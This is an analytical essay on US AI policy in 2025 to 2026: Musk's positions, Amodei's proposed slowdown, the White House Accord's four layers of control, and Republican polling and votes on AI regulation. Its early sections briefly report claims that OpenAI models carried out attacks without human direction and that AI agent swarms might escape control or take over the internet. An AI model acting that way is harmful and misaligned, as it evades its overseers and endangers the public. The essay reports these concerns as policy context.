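Eight days after Trump signed the order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly asked him to go further. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei wanted mandatory testing for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and AI that automates AI research. Anthropic's models would probably have faced the tests first, although Axios expected critics to accuse the company of trying to lock in its dominance. Musk's closest proposal was his July plan for rival labs to test each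 other's models, which would involve the government only if a developer ignored a serious danger.

### "Dario is right"

The September episode began on Saturday, September 12, when Amodei published another essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He argued that companies "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", as Murphy (2026) reports in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*. He worried that AI would soon improve itself faster than its makers could control it, and he pointed to attacks that OpenAI's models had carried out without human direction. He also warned that within six to twelve months, AI might be able to coordinate swarms of agents powerful enough to take over the internet, according to Garekar (2026) in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*.

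Amodei wanted companies to slow down enough for safety research to catch up, though he did not ask anyone to stop building AI. He proposed three stages. First, outside evaluators would work inside the leading labs with the same access as employees. AI companies in democratic countries would then coordinate their safety standards, and eventually governments would seek a global agreement that included China. Anthropic said it would take the first step immediately, whatever the others did. Amodei also asked Washington for an antitrust waiver, because competitors can break antitrust law by agreeing to hold back a product.

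Altman agreed within hours and promised that OpenAI would let in evaluators on the same terms. Musk replied on X the same day with "Dario is right," which Brewster (2026) used as a headline. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also indicated that they agreed, so Musk was one of five executives in agreement.

This was still a striking thing for Musk to write, because eleven days earlier he had told the G20's ministers that new technology should be legal by default, and in July he had said that people probably shouldn't press a stop button for AI even if they had one. It also put him publicly at odds with Trump, who had dismissed fears of extinction on September 10 while leaving Dallas. Musk would have been wiser to say nothing if he had cared only about staying in favor.

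But agreeing also suited his business. A limit on model capability would stop the leaders first and let xAI catch up, whereas xAI would stay behind if every company slowed down by the same proportion. The pause letter's limit at GPT-4 would have given him the same advantage in 2023.

Musk made no commitment for xAI in his post, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI had each made a specific one that outsiders could later check. Nobody seems to have reported that xAI let in evaluators on similar terms, delayed a model, or slowed its chip purchases because of the essay. xAI may have changed its approach without announcing it, but a company that had joined its rivals in a burdensome safety measure would have had good reason to say so.

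Trump replied the next day from his golf resort at Doonbeg, in Ireland. He conceded that "we can put guardrails", but said that a lot of "negative forces" were raising the subject and that the things they warned about wouldn't happen. He wanted the United States to stay ahead of China because "whoever wins with AI wins" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). On September 14 he went further, calling the fears a "sick conspiracy" and writing that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. One possible reason is that these leaders believe their own warnings.

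Grech (2026), in *Dario Is Right*, an essay in a personal newsletter, observed on September 17 that neither Musk nor Altman had since said anything in defense of the position they had endorsed five days earlier. That is a short time, and Grech may have missed a post. Still, Musk's only known contribution to the argument is the three words of the essay's title, which its subtitle says cost him nothing.

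### The antitrust waiver and the lawsuit

Sacks rejected the idea that the companies needed anything from Washington. He wrote on September 13 that he supported a decision to slow down if their unreleased models were frightening enough, but told them to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He suspected them of "regulatory capture", meaning seeking rules to protect themselves from newer competitors. He also thought they were worried about being sued if one of their products enabled a damaging cyberattack.

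Sacks was right that one company can legally slow down on its own, but it would fall behind its competitors, as Musk had warned the state governors in 2017. A joint slowdown would solve this problem, but agreements among competitors to produce less get the most scrutiny under American antitrust law.

Trump could have helped without going to Congress. The Defense Production Act, which Biden used to make AI companies report on their models, allows a president to approve voluntary agreements among competitors for national defense. It also gives participating companies a defense against antitrust claims. Asking Trump to approve such an agreement would have been an obvious next step if Musk wanted the slowdown he had endorsed, but there is no sign that he asked.

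Amodei's worry turned out to be reasonable. On September 18, six days after his essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, as the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. They argued that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement. Competitors don't break antitrust law merely by expressing the same opinion, so the subscribers will have to show that the companies made an agreement. Musk's three words are weak evidence of one. The suit may be the only harm his post has done him, but he probably didn't foresee it, so it isn't evidence of what he was willing to sacrifice.

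### The accord of September 29

Trump had been planning to call in the heads of the AI companies, and on September 29 he hosted them for lunch at the White House. They then signed a short document called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signers were Musk, Amodei, Zuckerberg, Google's Sundar Pichai, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Nvidia's Jensen Huang, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Musk was suing Brockman at the time.

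The accord asks companies that train or deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment, during training and after release. These cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and are meant to keep models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
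3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to work out safety standards. These meetings somewhat resemble the regular calls Musk proposed in July, but the accord doesn't require the important part of his plan, which was showing unreleased models to rivals.

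No law enforces the accord's measures. Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding" and that AI companies should police themselves. The text allows that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility" thanks to Trump's leadership. The accord can't have settled much between the two men, since both could sign or praise it.

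The third layer resembles the audits in SB 1047, but the accord, as Mascellino describes it, doesn't limit what a company may release, as that bill did. It also doesn't slow anyone down, although two weeks earlier four of its six signers had publicly favored a slowdown or led companies that did. Outside evaluation is the only part of Amodei's plan that survived in some form.

Carrying out the accord would mean real changes for xAI. The second layer is a team that checks on safety, and Musk had argued in February that safety didn't need its own department. The fourth would have directors of SpaceX, which Musk controls, oversee something he runs. SpaceX doesn't seem to have announced that it has appointed a committee of directors to do this or hired an outside auditor. Either announcement would be good evidence that Musk took the accord seriously.

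### From AI to "super intelligence"

On the day of the accord, Trump also signed an order requiring federal agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence". It gave his science adviser 60 days to propose a legal definition. Until there is one, as Constantin explains, the new term covers the same technology that the law already calls AI. That includes an agency chatbot that answers questions about passports.

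Musk took up the term five days later, on the morning of October 4, when he posted that there would be no more AI and that SI was better. That morning he also described SpaceX as a superintelligence company and agreed to turn SpaceXAI into SpaceXSI.

The new name is weak evidence about safety policy, and it may be only a joke or a favor. It flatters Trump, requires almost nothing of Musk, and suits a company that sells shares on the promise of superintelligence. Still, Musk helped make that word famous in 2014 by recommending Bostrom's book, which used it as the name of a danger. People who want to ban or slow down superintelligence need a word for it that doesn't also cover passport chatbots. Musk chose to help blur that difference, although he understands it better than nearly anyone around Trump.

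He and Trump do not seem to have quarreled publicly over AI in the months that followed. On a podcast, Musk repeated his idea that rival labs should check each other, but no reports from that autumn link him to a new federal safety measure or a binding commitment by xAI.

### Whether he asked for anything that would have cost him

Musk is not known to have pressed Trump in 2026 for any safety measure that would have hurt Musk's own interests. In May he either opposed a mild measure or ignored it. In September he publicly endorsed a slowdown without committing his company to it, and he dropped the subject when Trump objected. Trump himself wanted Musk to sign the September accord.

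Musk's defenders could fairly object that nobody outside the White House knows what he says to Trump in private, and he may have argued for caution over lunch on September 29. The companies' public call for a slowdown probably also put some pressure on Trump, who went from calling the danger a hoax to presiding over a safety accord in about two weeks. Musk's support made the call harder to dismiss as Amodei's scheme, since Musk was the only signer of the accord who had helped pay for Trump's return to power. But Altman, Hassabis and Nadella had backed the call too, a string of security incidents had alarmed the public, and the midterms were close, so Trump had plenty of other reasons to want a ceremony that committed him to nothing.

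Musk could easily have thought of a request that risked a lead for xAI, Trump's goodwill or Republican seats. He could have offered evaluators the same access to xAI that Anthropic and OpenAI had promised, asked Trump to protect a joint slowdown from antitrust suits, or made some of his midterm donations, then in the hundreds of millions of dollars, depend on a stronger testing rule.

Amodei had less access and took more risks. Early in 2026 the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk because it wouldn't allow the military to use its AI for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. Amodei had a commercial interest in strict rules, as Sacks said, but he kept asking for them after the government had shown it was willing to punish his company. Musk, whose rockets and satellites depend on federal contracts, had even more to lose from a fight with Trump, but he had started one over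 the deficit in 2025.

Trump could also be persuaded. Between May 21 and June 2, Wiles, Bessent and Cairncross shortened the testing period and showed him that enough of the industry would go along, which revived an order he had publicly rejected. Support from the AI company owned by Musk, Trump's largest donor, might have kept the period closer to 90 days, but Musk isn't known to have offered it. Trump's decisions in 2026 are poor evidence of Musk's influence with him on AI safety, because Musk isn't known to have made a request that Trump could grant or refuse.

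## What Republican voters and politicians want on AI

Trump and a handful of advisers made nearly all the decisions that went the accelerationists' way in 2025 and 2026. The broadest version of the capture claim is that Republican voters and politicians came to share the accelerationists' views. Most of the evidence that doesn't depend on Musk, from polls, votes in Congress and the conduct of Republican governors, goes against this.

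### What pollsters found before the midterms

Several news organizations polled Americans about AI in the autumn of 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago. The Yeshiva World's *AI ANXIETY* reports a CNN poll, and *美國選民憂 AI 威脅* (2026), from the Taiwanese site Yam News (蕃新聞), reports one by Reuters and Ipsos. *Trump and AI* (2026), a one-page release of an online poll, deserves less weight because it names no sponsor.

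| Poll | When and whom | Position | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC | September 24–28, 2,140 adults | AI is developing too fast | 54% | 76% |
| CNN/SSRS | Released September 24, adults | The government has not done enough to regulate AI | 63% | 85% |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Six days ending October 5, registered voters | The government should regulate AI more strictly | 61% | 80% |
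| Unnamed sponsor | September 15–16, 1,007 likely voters | Safety is a higher priority than innovation | 73% | 80% |

A majority of Republicans took the cautious side every time. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) put Republican support for more regulation at 61 percent. Navigator is close to the Democrats, but Reuters and Ipsos found the same figure. Only 8 percent of adults in the AP-NORC poll held the accelerationists' view that AI was developing too slowly, and even if all of them were Republicans, they would make up less than a third of the party.

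In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86 percent of Americans said AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9 percent said they should not. If Republicans were 30 percent of the sample and accounted for all the opponents, 70 percent of them still didn't object. Steven Kull, who directs the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, drew a similar conclusion from a survey of 1,202 adults in the summer of 2025. He found the public wary of government regulation, but more wary of unconstrained AI.

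Republican opinion is less settled than these majorities suggest. In the *Trump and AI* poll, 77 percent of Republicans approved of Trump's job performance, and practically none were unsure. On his AI policy, 40 percent approved, 18 percent disapproved and 42 percent were unsure. Many of the unsure Republicans might follow Trump if he campaigned hard on AI.

Republicans are also friendlier to AI than Democrats are. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that Republicans care more about using AI to grow the economy and compete with China. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 43 percent of Republicans wanted limits on data centers, compared with 69 percent of Democrats. According to Axios (2026), OpenAI's reputation score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. This is the best sign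 in the polls that Republicans are warming to the industry, but the gap would also grow if Democrats came to view it less favorably, and Axios reports that they have.

Politicians can't easily tell which position would win them votes. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports that a New York Times/Siena poll in September gave Republicans a small lead on the issue. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a large Democratic lead. In the AP-NORC poll, the parties were almost level, and 39 percent of adults trusted neither.

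Voters can also want AI regulated without fearing extinction. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 84 percent of voters saw AI as a threat to American workers, while 62 percent worried that it could escape control and endanger humanity's future. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Millman, 2026) reports that distrust of Big Tech crosses party lines. Kahn adds that many religious Christians see AI as a kind of false god. These worries conflict with the accelerationists' position, but they don't make the Republican majority a movement for AI safety.

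### How advocacy groups asked the question

Polls by groups that want AI regulated have found larger Republican majorities, and one of these polls was about Musk. In early 2025, Transformer reported that the poll, by the research group AI Policy Institute, found that 76 percent of Republicans preferred Musk's views on AI to Andreessen's and 81 percent wanted Musk to devote "significant time" to AI policy. Among voters of all parties, 62 percent wanted the administration to focus on Musk's proposals and 11 percent on Andreessen's.

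Transformer gave no date, sample size or wording for the poll. The wording matters a lot because respondents were choosing between two men as well as two policies. Musk had just helped elect a Republican president, and many Republicans had probably never heard of Andreessen, so a voter who liked Musk and knew nothing about AI could easily have picked him. The result also depends on how the pollster summarized each man's views.

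For *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, avoided the first problem by showing voters quotations without the speakers' names. The quotations came from Andreessen, Sacks, Altman, Pope Leo XIV and Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri who wants AI regulated. Voters agreed most with the pope, then with Hawley, so the accelerationists did badly even without Musk as the alternative. But the ranking covers voters of all parties, and the institute chose the quotations.

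In May 2026, the day after Trump called off the signing of his order on AI testing, the Future of Life Institute released a poll of Republican voters. Kahn reports that 79 percent wanted the government to test AI models for safety before release, and 87 percent wanted it to have the power to block models that threaten national security. The second figure shows little about voters' views on AI, because few would oppose blocking any product described as a threat to national security.

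Americans for Responsible Innovation surveyed 750 Republican voters on May 8–10 for its *National Tracking Poll* (2026), which had a margin of error of four points. The group first asked how concerned they were that "foreign adversaries, terrorists, criminals, or hostile governments" could exploit AI to harm Americans, and 83 percent were at least somewhat concerned. It then told them that President Trump was considering a plan to let the government test advanced AI for national security risks before release. Seventy-seven percent supported the plan and 13 percent opposed it. The group published its questions, and their wording may have influenced the answers.

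Both steps probably raised support. The opening question got people thinking about terrorists, and the mention of Trump gave Republicans a reason unrelated to AI to agree. Partisans often follow their leader on subjects they know little about. In Washington Post–ABC News polls, Republican support for missile strikes on Syria was 22 percent when Barack Obama proposed them in 2013 and 86 percent after Trump ordered some in 2017.

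Another result from the same survey is more informative, because respondents had to choose between policies. The Hill's *Majority of Republicans support mandatory AI testing* (2026) reports that 71 percent preferred mandatory testing, 17 percent preferred voluntary testing by companies, and 12 percent wanted no testing before release. A few weeks later, Trump signed a voluntary plan, similar to the option only 17 percent had chosen. The group played this down, as might be expected when it was lobbying Trump. In *Republicans Overwhelmingly Back White House’s AI Oversight Proposals*, Rocco wrote that the poll showed voters' "strong alignment" with Trump's statements on safeguards.

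Other advocates' polls found similar results. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that majorities of both parties preferred mandatory safety standards to deregulation, in a survey of 1,007 likely voters on June 10–11. The institute's list of questions (2026) describes safety tests as checking whether models could help with cyberattacks, bioweapons or nuclear attacks. That description is fair, but it makes the tests hard to oppose. In the Institute for Family Studies' *By 20 to 1, Americans Want the White House to Safety Test*, 88 percent of voters wanted AI evaluated for national security and 87 percent for its effect on children and families.

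In advocates' polls, Republican majorities mostly range from 70 percent to the high 80s, while in news organizations' polls they range from 54 to 63 percent. Wording probably explains part of the difference, although the pollsters also asked about different things. Wording can't explain the majorities themselves, because they also appeared in polls whose sponsors had no stake in the answer.

### The vote on the ban on state AI laws

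Republicans in Congress had their clearest chance to side with the accelerationists in 2025, when Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws. The House passed the ban in May as a few paragraphs of Trump's tax and spending bill, by 215 votes to 214. Less than two weeks later Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, admitted that she hadn't known the ban was in the bill and would have voted no if she had. The House vote is therefore poor evidence of what its members thought about AI.

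In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas led the effort to keep the ban, and his fellow Republican Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee defeated it. She had briefly agreed with him on a five-year version with exceptions for laws on child safety and the use of people's voices and likenesses. Then she decided the exceptions were too weak and offered an amendment to remove the ban. The Senate adopted it 99 to 1 on July 1, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting against it.

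Fifty-two Republican senators voted to remove the ban, but they didn't necessarily all want the states to regulate AI. Cruz himself voted to remove it once he had lost, and others may have done the same. Republicans held 53 seats and the Democrats were united, so Blackburn needed only three other Republicans to win. Still, the accelerationists had failed to hold their party together on one of their main goals.

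Opponents of the ban also had reasons largely unrelated to catastrophe. *Poll: Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump's AI agenda* (2026) quotes Blackburn as saying "we can't block states from standing in the gap" to protect people, including Tennessee's "creators and precious children". Her state has a large music industry and a law against imitating singers with AI. She said this applied until Congress passed a federal law overriding the states' laws, so she didn't object to a national standard in principle. Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* counts 17 Republican governors who publicly opposed the ban. Their letter came from Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, Trump's former press secretary. Governors tend to resist any federal ban on state laws.

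### Republicans who want AI rules of their own

Hawley has gone further than most of his party. In September 2025 he and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would require developers of the most advanced models to put them through a government testing program before release or pay at least $1 million a day. The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same computing threshold as SB 1047, and the program would test them for loss of control. It has not become law, but it would impose stricter requirements on AI companies than anything Musk is known to have asked Trump for.

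Most Republican proposals address more familiar harms. Fortune (2026) reports that Governor Ron DeSantis backed legislation to protect Floridians from higher electricity prices caused by data centers. Even Cruz co-wrote the Take It Down Act, a 2025 federal law against publishing sexual images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Someone can support such laws and still want no limits on how powerful a model may become.

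The White House has resisted Republicans who tried to regulate frontier models. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, proposed a bill requiring developers of these models to publish safety and child-protection plans. In February 2026, Trump's officials told the state senate that they opposed the bill outright. The bill failed in a legislature that Republicans controlled, so the dispute was within the party.

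### The Bannon letter

That May, Steve Bannon, who advised Trump in his first term and hosts the podcast *War Room*, and some 60 others signed a letter asking the president to require government testing of potentially dangerous AI models. It was the most direct challenge to the accelerationists from inside Trump's movement. Humans First, a conservative group, organized the letter, according to WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of ‘potentially dangerous’ AI systems*. Bannon told Axios that "we must have mandatory testing and government approval". Requiring government approval is close to licensing, which even the officials who favored testing had backed away from.

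Some of the signers had worked on AI policy for years. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* lists Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI and Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies. Two of these organizations published polls showing that Republicans agreed with the letter. An accelerationist could reasonably say that AI safety groups had recruited some conservatives and presented the result as a revolt by Trump's base.

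But the letter also had support those groups could not easily have manufactured. WCBM counts around three dozen church leaders among the signers, more than half the total. Amy Kremer, who chairs Humans First, has been an activist since the Tea Party protests of the Obama years. Bannon had been warning his audience for more than a year that AI could devastate employment. The signatures don't measure how many voters agree, but they show that people with a following in Trump's movement were willing to oppose his advisers by name.

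Six days after Humans First sent the letter, Trump called off an order much weaker than what the group wanted, and the version he signed in June was voluntary.

### Whether they count Musk as an ally

Bannon and Musk are enemies, though both say that AI might destroy humanity and both have advised Trump. In January 2025, after their fight over visas, Bannon told the Italian newspaper Corriere della Sera that Musk was "truly evil" and promised to have him thrown out of Trump's circle. The next month he told UnHerd that Musk was a parasitic illegal immigrant who wanted to "play-act as God". When Musk fell out with Trump that June, Bannon urged the president to deport him and take over SpaceX.

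Bannon sees Musk as one of the people the country needs protection from. His objections are mostly about immigration and the power of billionaires, but they also concern technology. He opposes transhumanism, the project of using technology to overcome the limits of the human body, and Musk owns Neuralink, which makes brain implants.

Musk has moved away from the people who now ask for limits on AI, as two open letters from the Future of Life Institute show. He signed the 2023 pause letter but not the October 2025 statement, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until it has public support and scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Bannon signed the 2025 statement. Musk had a commercial reason not to sign, because the ban would have applied to xAI's main goal, but he may also have thought it unenforceable.

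Other Republicans have been friendlier to Musk without working with him on AI. DeSantis announced his 2024 presidential campaign in a live conversation with him on Twitter. Greene chaired a House subcommittee named after DOGE. She came out against the ban on state AI laws on June 3, 2025, the same day Musk called the bill containing it an abomination, but he never took up her objection. But Hawley skipped the closed Senate meeting that Musk attended in September 2023 and called it a "giant cocktail party for big tech".

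In September 2026, Cruz was still repeating the odds of AI-caused extinction that Musk had given him. But he had also led the push to stop states from regulating AI, so hearing the warning directly from Musk had not persuaded him to support regulation.

Some advocates of regulation wanted Musk's help, including those who hoped he would speak out against the ban. If the AI Policy Institute's figures are roughly right, he would have had a large audience among Republican voters in early 2025. By 2026, advocates of regulation had found other spokesmen, and Kahn listed Musk with Sacks among Trump's "move fast and break things" billionaires.

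### Control of offices and opinion in the coalition

Commentators who seem to disagree about whether the tech right has taken over are often describing different groups of people. Around Trump's inauguration, Transformer wrote that a deregulatory faction of the tech right had "seized control". Frazier and Rozenshtein wrote in May 2026 that the broader Trump coalition was "hardly an accelerationist monolith".

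Both accounts can be right, because Transformer was writing about appointments, such as those of Krishnan and Kratsios, while Frazier and Rozenshtein were writing about the coalition as a whole, with the Bannon letter as their evidence. Transformer never claimed that Republican voters had become accelerationists, and the poll it cited suggested the opposite.

Frazier and Rozenshtein also saw a split inside the White House, where Bessent reportedly wanted Trump to sign the May order. That split is harder to reconcile with "seized control", but it came sixteen months later, after the Mythos scare. Even then, they conceded that the people claiming to speak for the AI labs might have won that battle.

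Whether control of offices matters more than opinion in the coalition seems to depend on who decides. Accelerationists did well when they had to persuade only Trump, as with the December 2025 order against state AI laws and the cancellation in May. They lost when they needed votes in the Senate, where a handful of Republicans could defeat them. These are only a few cases, and the Senate's rules and the senators' respect for states' rights also played a part. But the pattern is consistent with accelerationists being a small group that has the president's attention and little support outside the White House.

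A defender of the third version of the capture claim could reply that opinions matter little if nobody acts on them. Republican voters told pollsters that they wanted AI regulated and then voted mainly on other issues. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for his warnings about superintelligence, partly agrees. Yam News reports that he thinks AI isn't most Americans' top issue and shouldn't be. But nearly two thirds of registered voters told CNN that AI and data centers would be extremely or very important to their vote for Congress. People call many issues important when a pollster asks about them one at a time, so the CNN figure probably overstates how many would switch parties or candidates over AI.

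Michael Kleinman, who heads U.S. policy at the Future of Life Institute, told Kahn that the tech faction had won only for now, because opinion was "solidifying on both the left and the right". Frazier and Rozenshtein suggested that Trump's falling poll numbers might lead him to try "AI populism". Trump has less reason to do so than Republicans in Congress, because they face reelection and the Constitution bars him from another term.
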